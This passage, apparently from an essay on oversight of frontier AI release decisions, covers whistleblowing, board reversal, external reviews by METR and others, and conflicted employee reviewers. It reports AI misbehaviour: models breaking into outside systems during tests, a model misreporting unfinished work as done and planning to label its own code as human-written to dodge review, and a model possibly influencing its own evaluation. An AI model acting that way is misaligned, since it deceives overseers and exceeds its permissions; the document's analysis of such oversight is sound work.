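An employee cannot use this channel to report that the chief executive and the RSO followed every step but reached the wrong conclusion. The RSO also interprets the policy, so the RSO's own reading may decide a complaint about an ambiguous rule. The quarterly updates partly remedy this, because directors can notice when investigators keep rejecting complaints about the same rule. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but that review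 does not cover whether Anthropic's decisions were right.

Staff who have run out of internal routes can still resign and speak publicly, if their contracts allow it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the report. Anthropic has since committed in its policy not to use such agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns.

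David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in October 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which Robinson argued that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough and that the problem lay deeper than specific rules. His warning deserves attention because of his work on the reports, but OpenAI also lost a critic who would have worked on the next report, much as Axon lost critics when members of its ethics board resigned.

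### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was the job.

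Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Both accounts of the dismissals could be partly right, because a company can have a sound rule against sharing certain material, and a researcher whose job is to explain an incident to outsiders can break it in good faith. The board's Safety and Security Committee could help settle the matter by reading the messages and announcing whether they contained anything the evaluators had no right to see.

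In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. Employees who know only that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with an outside evaluator may well tell the next evaluator less.

California's SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns, but it probably would not cover conversations with METR, which is not among the recipients the law lists. Employees must take their information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The law applies to employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a breach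 of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Employees who do use those routes have fairly strong protection. A large developer must offer an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

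### Reversal by the board

A board can reverse any verdict but often learns of it late. Anthropic's directors receive the staff's objections to a Risk Report only after management has approved the report, when the models may already be on sale. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that its board reversed a release decision.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, writing that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The episode suggests that directors can exercise their formal powers only if staff and investors accept the decision, and that acceptance is hard to get when those people have not seen the evidence. Stopping one launch would be a much smaller step, however, and OpenAI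 has since rebuilt its board.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, will give the Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This may prove more useful to the committee than a new formal power, because it already had the authority to question management but lacked independent evidence on which to base its questions.

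### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic wants outside organisations to publish commentary on its Risk Reports, and calls the practice an experiment. It must complete at least one such review if a report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted". This means the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk.

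The RSO, the chief executive, the Board or the LTBT can each declare a report significantly redacted, so management cannot easily block that finding. But the finding about the model depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about whether the model meets the threshold. A company that decides its model falls just short can avoid the compulsory review that might have disputed that decision.

The LTBT can avoid the problem by requesting an external review of all or part of a Risk Report at any time, even if the model has not crossed the threshold. The review may be public or private. thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees had not used this power as of August 2026. They may have seen no need, since Anthropic was already arranging reviews voluntarily.

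Under the full procedure, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the Board and the LTBT, and asks for public commentary within 30 days. The reviewer sees everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The LTBT must approve the reviewer, who must also pass conflict-of-interest tests.

The commentary covers whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and what would reduce the risk further. The reviewer also judges whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance and whether any of them are relevant to a disagreement. Apart from confidential material, the reviewer may publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

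The reviewer cannot stop or reverse a decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report by the time the review starts, and Anthropic doesn't commit to answering the commentary or reopening the case. The company hopes eventually to have the whole review finished before the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust consider the report, which would give them an outside opinion while they could still act on it.

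### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, an outside organization, has reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments several times. In its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models pursuing the wrong goals was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right.

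Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the verdict of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) but did not accept much of its reasoning. According to its contents page, the report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of their training or the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that such methods would detect a higher risk.

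This distinction matters because a verdict that rests mainly on a model being too weak to do serious damage no longer holds once Anthropic trains a stronger one. A panel that read only the shared conclusion, "low risk", would miss this.

Jurkovic and colleagues had the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each redaction, since examples of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But such reasons apply most often to evidence of weakness, so even justified redactions can make a report misleadingly reassuring. An outside reader who has seen the withheld evidence can correct this by saying whether it is favourable or unfavourable, without revealing it.

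The terms of this review were more restrictive than the policy's procedure allows. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. It made no redactions. After feedback, METR changed some wording and improved part of its method but kept its conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers cannot know about a review that a company blocked.

METR published another review on November 5, after a much deeper investigation. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR had about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, interviewed employees, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on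 July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the investigation, writing in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Under Anthropic's policy, dramatic acceleration is one of two ways a model can meet the threshold for automating research, and meeting that threshold helps to trigger compulsory external review. METR was reviewing the report anyway, at Anthropic's invitation. Without that invitation, the people best placed to dispute the company's reading of the threshold would not have seen the data.

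Anthropic redacted many of METR's findings, including some that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would have exposed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster.

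McCandlish's argument about the roadmap is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment where they previously relied on Anthropic's. Cotra (2026) had objected to this kind of arrangement in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, so there is little an auditor can simply verify. Other researchers need the evidence to work out a good standard. METR's right to disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted findings helps readers decide how far to trust the review, but it doesn't give researchers that evidence.

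Reviewers have also influenced Anthropic in less visible ways. In May 2026, METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. This let outsiders follow how the argument changed under criticism.

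Preparing for a review can also turn up evidence. In July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts with software, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff assembling material for METR's review found transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

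### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for such access later that month. Evaluators had usually tested the finished model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so those tests could not have caught it. Evaluators also learn little from such tests about the company's monitoring or how it responds to warnings.

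On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of this work. thezvi quotes the scope of each.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage that trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
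| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks from early December; a longer follow-up planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo called the right to explain its working conditions an essential part of the deal.

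Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot. It can request more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack involved unreleased models, so this restriction covers the kind of model that outsiders have most reason to worry about. The Safety and Security Committee will see those results, but the public won't unless OpenAI releases the models.

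Critics objected mainly to the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thought employee interviews were important because they "help you find your blind spots".

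Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the assessors would investigate and set different terms for each. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissals, and asking colleagues why these conversations were happening when Altman had already committed to more.

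OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

The critics are right about the promise, and Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. The pilots are still a large improvement on what came before. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack began with two days on site and ended with six, and had so much material that they delegated heavily to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, found that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A team with four months can read much more of the material itself.

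The more serious gap for a review panel, which thezvi identified, is that none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Nobody will therefore ask whether SAG saw the right evidence or whether leadership took its advice. The follow-up with Transluce comes closest, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results inform its release decisions.

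### Auditors, regulators and courts

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, could fill some of this gap. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, so an auditor could start work a month before the standards are set.

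OpenAI has presented its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But doing these assessments is different from checking whether the company keeps its commitments. An assessor who finds a new kind of deception in a training run has done valuable research, but the company could still be skipping its own release procedure.

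Regulators can demand access that an assessor has to negotiate. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request documents, run its own evaluations and, if it finds a serious risk, restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. That is a small sum for a company preparing a trillion-dollar listing, so the investigation and publicity probably deter it more than the fine does.

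In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The totals may differ because the two sides count incidents differently or because OpenAI had not disclosed some of them, and the case could establish which.

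A court can often see more than any other outsider because it can require documents and sworn testimony. The public heard Mira Murati's evidence on the GPT-4 Turbo dispute only because Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, and by then the model had been out for more than two years, far too long for the verdict to be reversed. A lawsuit is better at exposing how a panel worked, and perhaps at making the next panel more careful, than at correcting a particular release.

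People who believe a model's answers harmed them can also sue. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI announced parental controls the following week. A family like theirs has no earlier route to a panel, because the people a refusal rule is meant to protect usually don't know the rule exists.

Governments can also act without reviewing a company's reasoning. An order like the one that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 takes effect much faster than a lawsuit, but officials do not have to explain which part of the company's safety argument was wrong, so a panel may learn little from the order.

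### Contesting a refusal or a ban

Users have no formal appeal when a model refuses a request. They can rephrase the request, rate the answer or apply for looser settings, such as the exemptions from some filters that Anthropic gives trusted users. Public complaints seem to work better than individual ones. After biologists complained about Fable 5's filter, Anthropic retrained it and sharply reduced wrongful fallbacks.

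OpenAI and Anthropic both let banned users appeal through an online form, but these users often receive only a general reason for the ban, which makes it hard to know what to dispute. Some social media users can appeal to an outside body, Meta's Oversight Board, but chatbot users have no equivalent. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain suspensions and to have people, not only software, handle complaints, but how far it covers chatbots is disputed.

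In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic reported about 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025. About 3.6 percent of banned users appealed, and about 3.3 percent of the appeals succeeded. If the same share of all bans had been mistaken, about 47,000 accounts would have been wrongly banned in those six months.

The true number could be much higher or lower. People who run networks of fake accounts may not bother to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed may overstate the error rate. But many honest users may give up after one notice, and a reviewer who sees the same evidence as the original filter will tend to repeat its mistake. Wrongful bans also do the most harm to people who obey them. The Tumbler Ridge attacker got around a ban by opening another account, while a small business that obeys one may lose months of work.

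The totals don't show how long appeals took, which rules produced the most reversals or whether a person read each one. A company could estimate its error rate without waiting for appeals by having reviewers who don't know the original reason recheck 500 random bans each quarter. If about 3 percent were wrong, the estimate would be accurate to within roughly 1.5 percentage points.

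## When the reviewers are employees of the developer

Most of the people who decide whether to release a model work for the company that wants to sell it. Few of them would knowingly approve something dangerous. But a sincere reviewer who follows every rule can still read doubtful evidence in the employer's favour, perhaps without anyone on the panel noticing.

### What an employee has at stake

Company stock is the most obvious stake. Suppose a reviewer holds $2 million of it, a launch would raise its value by 5 percent, and a disaster would make it worthless. Financially, the reviewer gains on average from the launch unless the chance of a disaster is above about 4.8 percent. This calculation leaves out harm to other people, because the stock can't fall below zero however many are hurt. Hardly any reviewers would do the calculation deliberately, but one who stands to gain $100,000 may find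 the reassuring parts of a report slightly more convincing than the worrying parts.

Career pressure affects reviewers more slowly. A reviewer who blocks a safe model visibly delays dozens of colleagues, while one who approves a dangerous model will usually see nothing go wrong. After a few years, approval feels like the competent choice. Leadership also decides whether to renew SAG members' one-year terms, which adds to the pressure.

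Loyalty to colleagues affects smaller decisions. A reviewer who has watched a friend work on a filter for months may accept a spoken assurance they would not accept from a stranger, or politely ask for one more test instead of objecting.

Belief in the company's mission is probably the hardest stake to deal with. A reviewer who accepts Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally can see a release as a safety measure, and can believe this just as strongly without owning shares. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The pledge weakens the motive of greed, but donors who expect their money to do good still have a reason to want more of it.

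Finally, reviewers may be judging their own work. Staff who test a filter they built use the attacks they had in mind when they built it. A model can also be involved in its own testing. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that was testing it, often under time pressure. The company did not think this created a significant risk in that case, but warned that a model with bad aims could influence its own evaluation, and that hurried teams may accept code they don't fully understand.

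### Why a larger panel doesn't help

Some of the reviewers' personal interests favour caution. A safety researcher may gain influence if a model looks dangerous, and nobody wants to have approved a catastrophe. But most of their other interests favour release. People who lose faith in the company also tend to leave, as David Robinson did, so the staff who remain are probably more optimistic than the full group who joined.

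As with reviewers who all read the same report, extra members do little about an error that everyone shares. If every reviewer underestimates a risk by *b* points, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of *s* points, the typical error of the average of *n* reviewers is

√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose the true chance of danger is 10 percent, the reviewers share a bias that lowers their estimates by 4 points, and their individual errors are typically 6 points. One reviewer's estimate is typically off by 7.2 points, the average of five by 4.8 and the average of fifty by 4.1. The average of fifty will be very close to 6 percent, and the reviewers' agreement will make that wrong number look reliable. Adding one reviewer with a 4-point bias in the other direction to the panel of five would cut the shared bias to about 2.7 points, while adding any number of reviewers with the original bias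 would leave it at 4.

### Auditors, drug advisers and a jar of coins

Auditors have the same problem, because the companies they audit choose and pay them. In 2002 Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment on how this affects auditors' judgment. Participants read identical information about a fictional company that was for sale, with some playing the buyer's auditor and some the seller's. They were asked to estimate the company's true value and promised a reward for coming close to impartial experts' estimates. The seller's auditors still gave estimates about 30 percent higher on average than the buyer's auditors did, so they apparently believed their biased estimates.

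In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues found that merely imagining a client biased auditors' judgments. They asked 139 professional auditors from one of the largest accounting firms to judge five ambiguous cases. Those who imagined that the company under audit had hired them were on average 31 percent more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules than those who imagined working for one of its business partners.

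This result probably holds in direction for release panels, especially when a company "cannot rule out" an ability, because ambiguous evidence leaves the most room for bias. The size of the effect is harder to estimate. Employees have real money and friendships at stake, which should make it larger, but they also have to live with the consequences of a bad decision, which may make it smaller.

US drug advisory committees are a closer match, because their members are experts who vote on a particular product. Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 of their meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that 28 percent of members disclosed a financial conflict, while about 1 percent withdrew. The link between conflicts and votes was weak, and excluding members with conflicts would not have changed any meeting's overall result.

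In 2014 Genevieve Pham-Kanter published a larger study of roughly 1,400 committee members who voted between 1997 and 2011. Members with no financial ties voted for a drug about 52 percent of the time, and members tied only to the company selling it did so about 63 percent of the time. The small group who served on that company's advisory boards voted for the drug about 84 percent of the time. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

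The two studies are compatible, because a minority of biased members seldom changes a majority vote, but a panel of employees doesn't have an unbiased majority. If five members each vote yes independently 52 percent of the time, the panel approves 54 percent of its cases. If each votes yes 63 percent of the time, it approves 73 percent, so an 11-point bias in each member becomes a bias of almost 20 points in the panel.

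Pham-Kanter's figures don't prove that money changed anyone's vote, since companies may hire experts who already like their products. The figures may also understate the problem at AI companies, because the drug advisers were consultants and investors with other careers, and no committee consisted entirely of the manufacturer's staff.

Many institutions respond to conflicts of interest by requiring people to disclose them, but in 2005 Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed how disclosure can backfire. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, using suggestions from advisers who could examine it closely. On average, advisers suggested $16.48 when they earned more for accurate estimates, $20.16 when they earned more for high estimates, and $24.16 when they earned more for high estimates and the estimators knew it.

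The estimators discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not enough, and their average estimate rose from $16.81 to $18.14. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned, or exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

Inside a company, disclosure probably does less harm than in the experiment, and also less good, because the chief executive already knows that SAG's members are employees. The experiment is more relevant to customers, who may see a note about conflicts in a system card and trust the conclusion nearly as much as before. Disclosure is more useful to someone who can act on it, such as an auditor who recounts a vote without the member who built the filter. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to avoid it if they had to disclose it, but few employees can avoid theirs.

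### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has twice relied on its own employees to decide whether a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", a threshold in the policy in force until February 2026. It asked them because its models were by then passing most of the automated tests meant to rule out that ability.

The Opus 4.5 system card of November 2025 describes a survey of 18 Anthropic technical staff, most of them recruited from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work. Anthropic decided in advance to treat the threshold as ruled out if fewer than half of the participants believed the model could completely automate a junior researcher, and if the median estimate of how much it multiplied their productivity was below three. Two participants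 called the model a near-complete replacement, with caveats, but none believed it had crossed the threshold.

Fixing the rule beforehand was good practice, because nobody could change it after seeing the answers. But the rule was very lenient. Even if eight of the 18 had answered that the model could do a junior colleague's whole job, the result would still have counted as a no.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 people, including staff from general research and infrastructure because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. It asked whether, given better tools, the model had a more than 50 percent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it already was one. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It concluded that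 they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and reported that 0 of 16 believed the model could do it.

| Model | Who answered | First answers | Follow-up | Anthropic's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users | 2 near-complete replacement, 0 threshold crossed | None reported | Threshold not crossed |
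| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of jobs | 2 already a replacement, 3 likely within three months, 11 unlikely | All five who answered yes | 0 of 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | 1 already a replacement, 4 a 50 percent chance within three months | None | "Consistent with" not being a replacement |

Anthropic had some reason to check. Several of the five had also answered that the model could not handle a week-long task even with human help, which is hard to reconcile with it replacing a researcher. The mistake was checking only the yes answers. Suppose eight of 16 people think the model could do the job, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Six believers and two doubters answer yes, and the two doubters withdraw after a follow-up. Nobody contacts the two believers who mistakenly answered no, so the final count is six when it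 should be eight.

When METR reviewed the argument, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 people below 50 percent and one unclear. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But it objected that the survey's title named the threshold and that a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

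The lowest answer available was also "Unlikely", defined as below 50 percent. If sixteen people had each put the chance at 40 percent, the result would still have been zero. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people write any number.

METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how much AI speeds up their work, even when they try. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. They believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Better tools have probably changed the effect since then, but the trial still shows how poorly people can estimate it. In the Opus 4.6 survey, staff estimated their own productivity gains at anywhere from 30 to 700 percent.

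thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, made the more basic objection that Anthropic had asked the wrong question. To rule out a dangerous ability, staff should think it very improbable, whereas the survey only asked whether it was more likely than not. thezvi also wondered whether the follow-up conversations had reminded people how much depended on not answering yes. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about advanced AI, called the procedure "totally against the spirit of the original RSP". But thezvi still thought the release was the right decision, and METR agreed with the verdict, mostly because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research in months of public use.

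Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the first answers, because critics would otherwise have had much less to work with. It had also reduced what it could gain from a favourable verdict by promising, in November 2025, to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A reviewer who knows that the report will be written anyway has less reason to prefer one answer. Other companies could adopt the same policy more easily than they could make their staff impartial.

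Five of 18 participants (28 percent) gave a worrying answer about Mythos Preview, compared with 31 percent in the first round for the weaker Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not follow up with anyone this time, although it suspected that a clarifying conversation would have lowered the numbers again. The survey was too small to show whether the newer model was no closer to replacing a researcher or whether staff had raised their idea of what a researcher does.

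thezvi, who also signs as Zvi, returned to the subject in *Claude Mythos the System Card* and objected to Anthropic's claim that the answers were "consistent with" the model not being a replacement. That is a weak test, since the same answers might be just as consistent with the opposite. By then, the survey mattered less because Anthropic had adopted a new threshold, which asks whether its models could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up progress. The verdict rested mainly on the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched their work. Anthropic acknowledged that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

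In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic relied most on employees' experience of using the model for its argument about AI research, and reported no staff vote. It supported their experience with mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses. The model stated a guess as fact in 41 of them, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one case it planned to label its own code as a human's so that the code would need one approval instead of two, but a permission check stopped it. The company also described ordinary sessions picked from near the middle of a ranking by usefulness.

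Outsiders can dispute examples of a model's mistakes more easily than a poll of employees. But a list of mistakes doesn't establish that a model can't replace researchers, who make mistakes too. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it had graded a sample of its employees' work in the same way. In July, Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff, and it later judged Mythos 5.1 to be "well below" them, keeping its assessment of the risk at low. In November, METR found that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed an early warning threshold. People with no stake in the answer thus read similar evidence differently, though this doesn't mean the employees were biased.

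### What insiders can do that outsiders can't

Employees have far more time with a model before launch than outside reviewers do. According to thezvi, the UK AI Security Institute had an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days, and Apollo Research did not have time to reach a formal assessment. METR began its official review of Anthropic's argument on March 6, 2026, a month after the launch. When METR tested Mythos 5 before release, it ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It thought a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

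Insiders also know where the tests are weak. Anthropic's staff found that one of their evaluations, which measures how much a model can speed up the training of a smaller one, had been running on whatever type of processor was free. When they repeated it on a fixed type, the score for Opus 4.7 rose from about 35 to 51 times the original speed. Someone who saw only the published score could hardly have found the fault. The company reported the correction even though the higher score made its model look more capable of accelerating AI research.

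There may also be too few qualified outsiders. Hatheway wrote in May 2026 that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70 percent of new PhDs in AI go straight into the private sector. Excluding all employees would deprive a panel of much of the knowledge it needs.

Financial stakes don't stop every employee from resisting their employer. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google chose not to renew it. But Kokotajlo could speak freely only after leaving, and the Google staff succeeded through numbers and publicity, which a panel of five working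 in private does not have.

Commercial pressure can also favour caution. In February 2023 Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. Companies that sell models to banks and hospitals lose business when a model is unreliable, and customers would soon have noticed GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports of its own work.

Commercial pressure on a developer works best when a failure is quick, visible and easy to trace to the company. It does little to prevent a slow decline in people's ability to monitor models, or to stop someone from building a weapon with the help of several companies' products. A panel can leave embarrassing answers to the sales department and should spend its time on harms that no customer would complain about.

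### Remedies inside the company

A review panel can use recusal, as research ethics committees do, when only some members have a conflict, such as having built the filter under review. If every member owns shares in the developer, recusal would leave no one to decide the case.

Separate reporting lines reduce the problem of people judging their own work. At Anthropic, the Alignment Stress Testing team critiques the capability report that other teams write, and both documents go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The critics didn't build the tests, but they still work for the executives who want a decision. Federal rules for large US banks go further by requiring the chief risk officer to report to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. The bank must also set the officer's pay so that it doesn't discourage objective assessments.

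There is some evidence that this helps. In 2013 Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found that large US bank holding companies with stronger and more independent risk management before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and lower exposure to extreme losses during it. Cautious banks may also have been more likely to choose independent risk officers, so the structure may explain only part of the difference.

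Having the board appoint members for fixed terms, as suggested earlier for SAG, would weaken career pressure as long as the company also protects members' next jobs. A reviewer whose term ends in three years may return to a team run by someone whose launch the panel blocked. The board's committee could require its approval for any change to a former reviewer's pay or position in the two years after their term, which would take little work for a panel of five or ten.

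Deferring equity has limited value. Reviewers who can't sell their shares for five years can't cash out the month after a launch, so they will still own the shares if a disaster happens in that time. This makes the earlier calculation accurate, but a reviewer with locked shares still expects to gain from any launch with less than a 4.8 percent chance of disaster. Replacing the shares with a fixed amount of cash at appointment would remove this incentive, since the payment would not depend on how a launch turned out. A company whose value is rising quickly would have to offer a generous amount to attract good reviewers. Cash would not change reviewers' loyalty to colleagues or their belief in the company's mission.

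Outside members are the main remedy for those two problems. Pham-Kanter found that advisers with ties to both sides did not lean towards either, which suggests looking for people who work with several developers. One outsider among four employees can easily lose every vote, so the seat is most useful if the outsider can also send written objections directly to the board. Companies may resist appointing someone who also advises a rival, and would at least need strict confidentiality rules.

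The remaining option is to have another team judge the case without knowing the first verdict, the launch date or, if possible, whose model it is. A 1995 experiment suggests that it matters when people learn which side they are on. Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of participants the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, assigned the two to opposite sides and paid them for accurately predicting what a judge would award. The two sides' predictions differed by about $18,600 when participants learned their side before reading the file, and by about $6,900 when they learned it afterwards.

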